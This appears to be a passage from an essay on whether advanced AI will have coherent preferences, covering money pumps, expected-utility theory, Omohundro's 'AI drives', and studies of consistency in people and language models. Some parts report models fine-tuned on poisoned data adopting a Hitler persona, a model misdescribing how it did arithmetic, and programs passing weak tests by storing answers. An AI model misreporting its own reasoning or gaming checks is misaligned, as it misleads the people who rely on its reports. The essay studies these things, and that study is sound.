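Suppose the forecaster bets on both opinions. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 60 cents to them, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry, so they buy both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. If they had given each outcome only 40%, they would have sold both tickets for 80 cents and then had to pay out $1. Only probabilities that add up to 100% avoid both losses. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

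Someone whose prices break the other rules of probability can lose money to similar bets. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Muehlhauser later ran, works through an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A bookmaker will buy or sell two tickets. The first costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it rains. The second costs 70 cents and pays $1 if the train is late, but is refunded if it stays dry. A third ticket, which pays $1 if it rains and the train is late, should then cost 42 cents, because 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, but the bookmaker prices it at 20 cents. A customer who sells the bookmaker the first two tickets and buys the third makes 40 cents if it stays dry and 10 cents if it rains, whether or not the train is late.

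Preferences can be inconsistent too, as in an example called a money pump. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something they like better. They start with A and pay $1 to swap it for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. They now have A again but are $3 poorer, and they are willing to repeat the trades.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

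In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what consistent choice amounts to when outcomes are uncertain. Their theorem is about an agent that chooses between gambles with known probabilities. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
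- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the risk of C is small enough, and keep B when the risk is large enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases.

An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can give every outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities: EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

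We can infer these numbers from an agent's choices. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $5 million has a utility of 1. If someone is indifferent between a certain $1 million and a 95% chance of $5 million, then $1 million has a utility of 0.95 for them. They should therefore prefer a certain $1 million (0.95) to a 90% chance of $5 million (0.9), and a 50% chance of $1 million (0.475) to a 45% chance of $5 million (0.45).

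Most people take the certain million in the first case but the 45% chance of $5 million in the second, and no utilities fit both choices. This is a version of the Allais paradox, and it breaks independence, because the second choice is just the first with a 50% chance of playing at all. Yudkowsky shows how someone with these preferences can lose money. Suppose a switch is set to A, the certain million, and a coin toss will decide whether you play. You pay a penny to move the switch to B, the 90% chance of $5 million. The coin lands in your favour, so now you prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back, leaving you two pennies worse off than if you hadn't touched it. But you lose both pennies only if you reconsider after the toss. Someone who decided beforehand to stay with B would pay one penny and get the gamble they wanted.

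Some people also reject independence. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than pick one. Expected utility theory rules this out, because a coin toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either of them. Defenders of the theory usually reply that "my daughter got the treat in a fair toss" is a different outcome from "my daughter got the treat". That makes the mother's preference consistent with the theory, but once an outcome can include how it came about, almost any choice can be made consistent in the same way.

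### The argument that AI will become coherent

The theorem describes agents that satisfy the axioms, but it doesn't show that any agent will satisfy them. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would come to satisfy them. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

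His argument starts with a system that acts to achieve some goal, no matter which. Improving its own software would help it achieve that goal from then on, so it has a strong reason to do so. But a careless change might alter its goals, and then its future self would work against its current ones. So it has to be clear about its goals before it changes anything. If it is supposed to play both chess and checkers, it also has to know how much each is worth, and a utility function records that.

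Inconsistent preferences would waste an AI's resources. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, says that markets and natural selection also push people and animals towards rationality, but only where a competitor is already exploiting a weakness. A self-improving AI could look for every weakness in its own design and fix those that would not take too many resources. In the limit, Omohundro said, it would behave as a rational economic agent.

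*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, objects that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales gives a good reason to doubt that it will be. He imagines an AI with circular preferences that designs its own successor. To break the circle, the AI has to remove or reverse one of its preferences. Say the successor prefers A to C, while the original prefers C to A. The successor will then pay to replace C with A, which the original regards as paying to make things worse. So an incoherent AI doesn't automatically have a reason to make its successor coherent.

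Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on self-improvement. He gives the example of Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges would explain all her trades. Decision theorists call her strategy dominated because another strategy, here not trading, does better in some way she cares about and no worse in any other.

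He makes the same point about a hospital administrator who only wants to save lives. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while teaching nurses better hygiene costs $10,000 and saves about a hundred. An administrator who pays for the transplant but not the training could save more people with the same money. If no change in spending would save more lives, the administrator's choices look as if each life had a consistent price, apart from some complications with very large items. The administrator doesn't need to have any price in mind and might be horrified by the idea.

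Yudkowsky concludes that if we can't see a powerful AI defeating its own purposes, we should by default model it as having probabilities and utilities. He admits that his examples are not proofs and that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he adds that an AI's inconsistencies might be too subtle for people to find, just as a chess beginner can't find a grandmaster's mistakes. This is a much weaker claim than that the AI would be perfectly consistent, and it is more plausible.

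### Can any behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else.

The same argument applies to money pumps. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent's preferences might still be consistent, because it might have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Katja Grace's AI Impacts essay *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that people do this whenever they travel. Someone who flies to Rome and back pays for two flights and ends up at home, but the airline hasn't money-pumped them,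 because they wanted the holiday.

Shah is right that, mathematically, calling an agent coherent tells us nothing until we know what kinds of things it cares about. Ronny Fernandez accepts this in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, but argues that if it is useful to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will at least seem directed at a goal. The robot's utility function is a list of its twitches, so we can't write it down until we know what the robot will do. But if we model a chess program as trying to win, we can correctly predict that it will beat us, even though we can't predict its moves.

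Yudkowsky gave a different answer in 2026. He argued that almost any form of reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to high scores, would remove a preference for going in circles. If the score depends on later results, an AI that wastes its moves will score badly, even if we can invent a utility function that assigns a high value to the waste.

This is a better argument than any appeal to the theorem, but it depends on developers rewarding results. They often do, for example when they reward a model for code that passes its tests. But if they reward a customer service model for being polite at every step, they select for how it acts rather than how the conversation ends. In a comment on a later post, Shah agreed that there are plausible arguments that AI will pursue goals, but said that they don't come from coherence theorems. So he and Yudkowsky disagree more about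 what the theorems contribute than about what trained systems will be like.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He defined a coherence theorem as one that proves an agent risks pursuing a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He examined the theorems that people cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments restrict beliefs but not preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

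Thornley thinks completeness is the weak point. Suppose you have to choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent between them, you would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, because the egg plus a dollar is better than the egg alone. But many people would still prefer neither. They have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

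A gap seems to create a money pump. You have the egg and don't prefer it to the album, so you may swap it for the album. You don't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so you may then swap back at the loss of a dollar. Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. Since you gave up the egg, you refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. This doesn't go against your preferences, because you didn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley proves that if an agent knows in advance which trades are coming and can plan for them, the policy protects it from every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against a preference.

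The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments for all four axioms, replied that the policy is irrational because a choice should depend only on what you can still get. Once the egg is gone, the fact that you could have kept it is no reason to refuse the poorer egg. Thornley answered that this might be true of ideal rationality, but he was asking what advanced AI systems will do. A system with a good memory could easily follow his policy, and would have a reason to, since it prevents losses. Thornley has the better argument about what AI systems will do, because an AI can avoid losing money without meeting a philosopher's standard of rationality.

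Another commenter asked whether the policy makes an agent's preferences complete in effect, since an agent that has given up the egg for the album then behaves as if it preferred the album to the poorer egg. Thornley roughly agreed, but said the agent would act like one with complete preferences only after it had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

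Shah objected to the word "theorem", saying that every theorem has assumptions. He proved a small theorem himself: if an agent puts a price on every possible swap and nobody can money-pump it, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. By the end, they agreed on nearly all the mathematics.

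Gaps in an agent's preferences may also be a sensible result of limited time. A commenter on Thornley's post suggested that an agent might have to think a hundred times as long to close some of its gaps, and that closing them arbitrarily could give it circular preferences. An agent that leaves a few comparisons open may therefore be less vulnerable to money pumps than one that rushes to settle them all.

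### Is coherence worth the cost?

Bales asks whether avoiding exploitation would be worthwhile for an AI. The benefits are smaller than the examples suggest. Somebody running a money pump on an AI has to know its preferences, want to exploit them and control the goods it wants. Someone like that could probably cheat the AI in other ways. Fraudsters make money by lying, and skilled investors make it by knowing more than the people they trade with. Neither needs the other party to have circular preferences.

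Full coherence also takes a lot of computation, and developers could put the same effort into making a system better at finance or engineering. Successful organisations seem to manage without it. On a board of three, Alice might rank the options Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies compete hard and still let their boards vote, presumably because such circular preferences seldom do them much harm.

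Bales also points out that Gustafsson's argument for continuity falls short of a true money pump. An agent that breaks this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of some terrible outcome, and still pay a penny when the risk is one in a trillion. That may be unwise, but the penny buys a lower risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed to end up worse off. Bales suggests that an AI designed to prevent suffering might reasonably behave like this if it treated infinite suffering as infinitely bad.

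He concludes that developers' efforts will make AI more coherent but not fully coherent, with the most improvement in situations that come up often or where others are likely to exploit its inconsistencies. Grace came to a similar view in 2021. AI Impacts describes advanced AI as becoming more coherent until further improvement isn't worth the effort. Grace thinks it would probably then be coherent enough that people couldn't anticipate its remaining inconsistencies. The remaining disagreement is about how coherent AI will become. The theorems can't settle that, and measurements of people and AI models are better evidence.

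AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that coherence arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices could frustrate. A proof checker like Lean has no such preferences, so nobody can money-pump it. Even training that penalizes wasteful trades doesn't have to produce complete preferences, because a system that followed Thornley's policy would avoid the same losses.

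### Coherence and logic

A coherent agent need not be a logical one, because the theorem concerns which gambles an agent picks, not how it picks them. A trained animal that always takes the larger pile of food may satisfy the axioms in those choices without deducing anything. Someone who is 99% sure that the moon landings were faked is also coherent if they assign a 1% chance to the landings being real and bet accordingly.

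Logic also doesn't determine how an incoherent agent should become coherent. The forecaster who said 60% and 60% could change to 60% and 40%, or to 30% and 70%, and would need evidence about the weather to choose well. Circular preferences aren't even a logical contradiction. "I prefer A to B, B to C and C to A" may accurately describe someone, but such preferences tend to lead to choices that leave the person worse off.

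Beliefs about mathematics are the exception, because making them fully coherent requires logical omniscience. A mathematician who is 80% sure of a provable conjecture is incoherent, and would lose a bet against somebody who had the proof. But nobody would call the mathematician foolish for being unsure. The logical inductor meets a more realistic standard that allows this kind of doubt.

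## Are smarter people and AI models more consistent in practice?

People with higher intelligence scores do clearly better on some reasoning problems and no better on others. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West spent years working out which problems fall into each group. They mostly gave American university students classic reasoning problems and compared their results with their scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam that correlates strongly with intelligence tests.

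### Intelligence and bias in people

In one kind of reasoning problem, people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, all living things need water, and roses need water, so roses are living things. Most students accept this argument because its conclusion is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, since steam engines also need water and aren't alive. Students with higher SAT scores reject such arguments more often. Stanovich and West found that performance on this and several similar tasks correlated with SAT scores at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

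In 2008 Stanovich and West reported seven studies in which many other biases had little or no correlation with SAT scores. These included anchoring, the sunk-cost effect, the attraction to certainty behind the Allais paradox, and framing effects, such as rating beef more highly when it is labeled 75% lean than when it is labeled 25% fat. In most of these studies, each student saw only one version of a question. Someone who sees both labels can notice that they mean the same thing, and brighter students tend to be more consistent when they see both. Stanovich and West concluded that intelligence helps people override a tempting answer, but only if they notice a reason to do so and know a better rule.

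Intelligence seems to help least with myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in a way that favours one's own side. In a 2007 paper, Stanovich and West asked students to rate factual claims about smoking, sex, alcohol and religion, and compared groups such as smokers and non-smokers. Across eight comparisons and 1,484 students, they found very little evidence that the more able students were less biased. In another study, about 78% of American students wanted to ban a dangerous German car from American roads, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban an equally dangerous American one. Students with high and low SAT scores favoured their own country about equally. Being inclined to think carefully doesn't seem to help much either. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* cites a study by Macpherson and Stanovich in which open-mindedness and enjoyment of thinking were unrelated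 to how one-sided people's arguments were.

People also tend to think that others are more biased than they are themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich tested for it in 2012 in two studies, one with 482 students. They described classic biases and asked the students how prone they and other students were to each. The blind spot was no smaller in students with higher SAT scores, and if anything slightly larger. These students might have judged correctly that they were less biased, but students without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases. Experience may not reduce the blind spot either. *Biases in ecological research* reports one twice as large in senior scientists as in early-career ones.

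Intelligence may still affect what people believe. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, people who scored higher on a combined measure of cognitive sophistication held fewer false beliefs about the disease, with correlations of −0.34, −0.40 and −0.46 in the three countries. In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues tested whether people's preferences were consistent. They had more than a thousand Dutch adults make a series of investment choices, then checked whether any utility function could explain each person's choices. People with more education and higher incomes chose more consistently. Education is only a rough stand-in for intelligence, but this result is close to what we would expect if the coherence argument is right.

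### A survey about hot messes

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents are less coherent. He tested this with the help of 14 acquaintances, all of whom had or were working towards a doctorate. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings or knew the hypothesis, so the raters could not simply apply their own theory of how the two are related.

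Within each category, the smarter one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The raters also judged AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence.

That disagreement isn't surprising, because the question about coherence combined three questions: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on all three. A person who wants a career, a family and a garden does badly on the first, but may pursue those goals without wasting effort.

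Sohl-Dickstein himself raised a related problem, that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and only look messier because we understand less of what it does. He also pointed out that a smarter agent could be less coherent and still more effective. An agent with ten times the ability that wastes half of it still has five times as much to use. The survey measured a few scientists' opinions of intelligent things and is weak evidence about how those things behave.

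### Splitting error into bias and variance

Three years later, Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same tasks many times and split their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. An archer whose arrows all land a foot to the left of the target has a large bias and little variance, while one whose arrows land all around it has little bias and a large variance. Hägele and colleagues then divided variance by error and called the result error incoherence. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if all its error comes from random variation.

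They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so all are well behind today's best models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), real programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would feel about being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to nearly every question. On one question about disconnection, which they picked because its answers varied so much, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt.

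Their clearest finding was that error incoherence rises with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions on programming tasks. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, they split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had much higher error incoherence, though its accuracy was about the same. This rules out question difficulty as the explanation, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes erratic answers. A model might reason for longer because it is already confused. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

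The results for model size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error incoherence. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Incoherence on the hardest questions also rose with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models.

A more artificial experiment gave a clearer trend. The researchers wrote a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function, and trained small networks to imitate its steps. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of many starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the networks learned the right target sooner than they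 learned to reach it reliably. However, a small network may miss the target on average because it can't follow the path, so its bias is weak evidence of what a capable system with the wrong goal would do.

Averaging several attempts makes errors less random. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias squared is 0.16 and variance is 0.24, averaging four answers cuts variance to 0.06 and error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, from 60% to 27%. This works for exam questions, but an AI agent can't use averaging to undo an action it has already taken, such as deleting a database.

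### Does error incoherence just measure accuracy?

The 0.16 and 0.24 in that example come from a model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average score is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of perfect, so bias squared is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4, so error incoherence is 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6, the same as the model's accuracy.

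If a model answers a single question correctly with probability p, this scoring gives a squared bias of (1 − p)², a variance of p(1 − p), and a total error of 1 − p. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it always equals p. Any improvement on the question therefore makes the model more "incoherent". For example, going from 10% to 90% accuracy raises its error incoherence from 0.1 to 0.9.

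Hägele and colleagues scored the programming tasks in nearly this way, since each unit test either passes or fails. For a single test, their measure equals the pass rate. But they add up variance and error over many tests before dividing, so the overall result can differ from the average pass rate. A model that always passes one test and never passes another has an average pass rate of 50% and an error incoherence of 0. A model that passes each test half the time has the same average pass rate but an error incoherence of 0.5.

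Differences in accuracy also can't explain the finding about long reasoning. The models generally did worse on questions that took them longer, so the measure would have fallen if it simply tracked accuracy, but it rose.

The finding about model size is less secure. For multiple-choice questions, the main measure compares probabilities on a logarithmic scale, which creates a different problem. Hägele and colleagues tested the models of different sizes by having each attempt name one option. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) shows how the measure behaves in that case. If a model's most common answer is right, its error incoherence is close to 1, however rarely it makes a mistake. The model that is right 60% of the time therefore gets about 1 instead of 0.6. A model that is right eight times out of nine also gets 1, while one that gives the same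 wrong answer eight times out of nine gets 0.125.

Over a set of questions, error incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It always gives the same wrong answer to five of them and gets the other five right eight times out of ten. That makes 60 wrong answers, 10 of which differ from its usual answer, so its error incoherence is 17%. A larger model always gives the same wrong answer to one question, always gets four right, and gets the other five right nine times out of ten. It gives 15 wrong answers, 5 of which differ from its usual answer. The larger model differs from its usual answer half as often as the small model, but its error incoherence is twice as high, at 33%.

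Graham and colleagues then measured the same data in four other ways, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four measures improved from the smallest to the largest model in all three families. The two papers address partly different questions. Larger models contradict themselves less, but a larger share of their remaining errors may still be random, because they have stopped making many of the systematic ones.

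Critics made a similar complaint online soon after the paper came out. Error incoherence doesn't measure how often a model errs. If a model's variance is one in a thousand and its squared bias is one in a million, nearly all its error is random, even though it rarely errs. A model that answers A to every question has an error incoherence of 0, even if most of its answers are wrong. The critics also thought the paper's summary overstated how often larger models had done worse.

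Hägele and colleagues accepted some of this criticism. They called the measure "incoherence" in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, but call it "error-incoherence" in the current version. In their revised summary, they describe the relationship between the measure and model intelligence as inconsistent, and say they care about what errors look like, not how frequent they are. They still defend the measure, arguing that the mix of errors is worth knowing because developers work hard to reduce total error but not to change the mix. That is reasonable, as long as nobody takes a high score to mean that a model's behaviour is chaotic.

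### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

A year earlier, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had found in *Utility Engineering* that larger models have more consistent preferences. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as getting a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked them to choose one, replying only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

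They then tried to explain each model's choices by a utility function that allows for some randomness. Every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility one point higher than y and both spreads are 1, for instance, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

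This fitted the choices of larger models better, and those models had fewer circular preferences. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utilities that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires. When they answered in their own words, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

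However, the test gave the models no way to indicate that they had no preference, so it could not reveal the preferential gaps that Thornley describes. Graham and colleagues suspect that some choices came from indifference. They cite Ariba Khan and colleagues, who added a neutral option to similar comparisons and found that GPT-4o chose it every time.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether the preferences stay consistent when the options change slightly. If a model prefers a new park to a new library, it should also prefer a better park to the same library. The researchers took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote three worse and three better versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, models passed only about 60% of comparisons.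 Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on did best, at 80%.

This is a strict test, because a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. The models' choices were not fully consistent, but they mostly moved in the right direction. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

Neither larger size nor reasoning reliably improved the results. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25% of the comparisons, the middle one 54% and the largest 41%. Reasoning raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%, but it lowered the result for another model, GLM-4.5, from 80% to 71%.

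Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, got results closer to those of Mazeika and colleagues. Most earlier studies had only asked models what they would prefer, so they made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When the tasks were answering questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Some weaker models tended to choose whichever option was in a certain position, which also creates circular preferences. Without the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For longer professional tasks, the same exclusion left almost no trend (−0.25). Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because a model that picks by position is incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair, but it means part of the improvement comes from larger models no longer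 favouring a position rather than from better-organised values.

A model can also have consistent preferences without acting on them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94% of held-back choices. They then tried to use these preferences to get the models to work harder but, according to Wang and colleagues, found no reliable effect. By contrast, a person who says they would love to win a holiday usually makes some effort to win one.

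### Training can change consistency without changing ability

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 questions that a coherent model should answer the same way every time, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times and had another AI model sort the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from small ones to Claude Fable 5, averaged 1.06 positions per question. Developers deliberately train their models to give particular answers to many of these questions, so this doesn't show that the models are consistent about everything.

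The same test gave very different results for versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on narrow material. The original model described itself the same way all 20 times. After training on code with hidden security flaws, it gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. That version was also worse at school mathematics than the original, so its inconsistency might have been a side effect of general damage. But several other versions contradicted themselves more than the original while doing just as well at mathematics. One was trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Hitler's biography. When asked who it was, it sometimes answered as Hitler, and it was equally likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?"

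Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data restored consistency to its original level in two versions trained on politically slanted economics answers. Training made an even larger difference in the test by Ajayi and colleagues, where GLM-4.5 passed 10% of the comparisons when it had only learned to predict text and 80% after further training. However, they had to measure the earlier version's choices differently.

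## How do the strongest AI systems reason?

The version of GLM-4.5 that passed only 10% of the comparisons had only learned to predict text, as every language model does at first. The model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Being able to do physics helps a model predict the last line of a worked physics problem, so models learn skills this way as well as facts. They also pick up human habits, including bad ones.

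Developers turn such a model into a reasoning model with reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem whose answer is 42, and four of them end in 42. Training makes the steps in those four more likely and the steps in the other twelve less likely. The model learns to split up problems, look for mistakes and start again because attempts that do these things more often end in the right answer, so nobody has to show it how to reason.

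The program usually checks only the answer, so an attempt in which two mistakes cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the science of whether AI "reasons" is far from settled.

### Fallible generators and strict checkers

The strongest systems also make many attempts when people use them, and they test the results with outside tools. A model might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, or write a proof and submit it to Lean. The model is the generator, which may be wrong most of the time, and the tool is the checker. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis used both. The design is as old as AI, since the Logic Theorist also combined fallible rules of thumb with strict rules of inference, but the generators are much better now.

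Generating many attempts and keeping one that passes a check only works if the checker is strict. If one attempt in a thousand is correct, 5,000 attempts have a more than 99% chance of including a correct answer. But if the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the bad attempts, about 50 wrong answers will pass along with about five right ones, so an accepted answer is probably wrong. Software tests often have gaps like this. If a test tries a sorting program on only three lists, a program that just stores the answers for those three lists will pass.

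A system without a checker can compare its own attempts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tried this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed, and 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. The system asked a model for one move at a time, threw out answers that showed warning signs, and kept asking until one move led every other by a set number of votes. It solved the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

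Suppose the model gets each move right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, its wrong answers for a given move are all the same. The chance that the wrong move gets four votes ahead first is about (1/99)^4, or one in 96 million. Over a million moves, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1%. But voting can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

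In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, often match something people can name, such as Texas or "a number ending in 6". They traced how features affect one another, then tested the results by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

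When Haiku adds 36 and 59, two pathways work at the same time. One estimates the size of the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives something near 92. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combines the two results and answers 95.

A child who follows the school rule adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 3 and 5. This rule provably works for numbers of any length. Haiku's method has no carrying and depends on a good enough estimate. If the estimate had been 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85 instead of the correct 95.

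Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it got the answer. Haiku replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the calculation in that conversation and found the same two pathways. They think the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, but learned to add through a separate process. People can also be wrong about how they reached a decision, as the fire lieutenant was when he credited extrasensory perception for his decision to leave the kitchen. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence about the method. Written working is somewhat different, because the model can use each line it has written to produce the next.

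The model also uses this method outside arithmetic problems, which suggests it isn't just recalling memorised sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They also found a simple chain of inference. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku first activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California, it answered Sacramento.

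These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other models seem to add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them by something like turning the hand of a clock.

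Shortcuts like these can fail where the school rule would not. The models in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) look only one digit ahead when deciding whether to carry. But 4,996 + 5,003 is 9,999, while 4,996 + 5,004 is 10,000, so someone writing the answer from left to right has to check the last digits to be sure of the first.

### Believable conclusions

Language models also learned a human bias from text. In 2022 Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind gave models the kind of argument that misleads students, such as the one that concludes roses are living things. Like people, the models were more likely to accept an argument if its conclusion was believable, whether or not the conclusion followed from the premises. They also did better on a puzzle about testing a rule when the rule was realistic than when it was arbitrary.

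In 2024 Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues reported that the larger versions of Google's PaLM 2 were more logical than people on such arguments but still made some of the same systematic errors. Today's reasoning models can also rewrite the argument as "all A are B, and C are B, so C are A" before judging it. Because nobody has beliefs about A, B and C, this should weaken the bias, though probably less in a model that has to answer at once.

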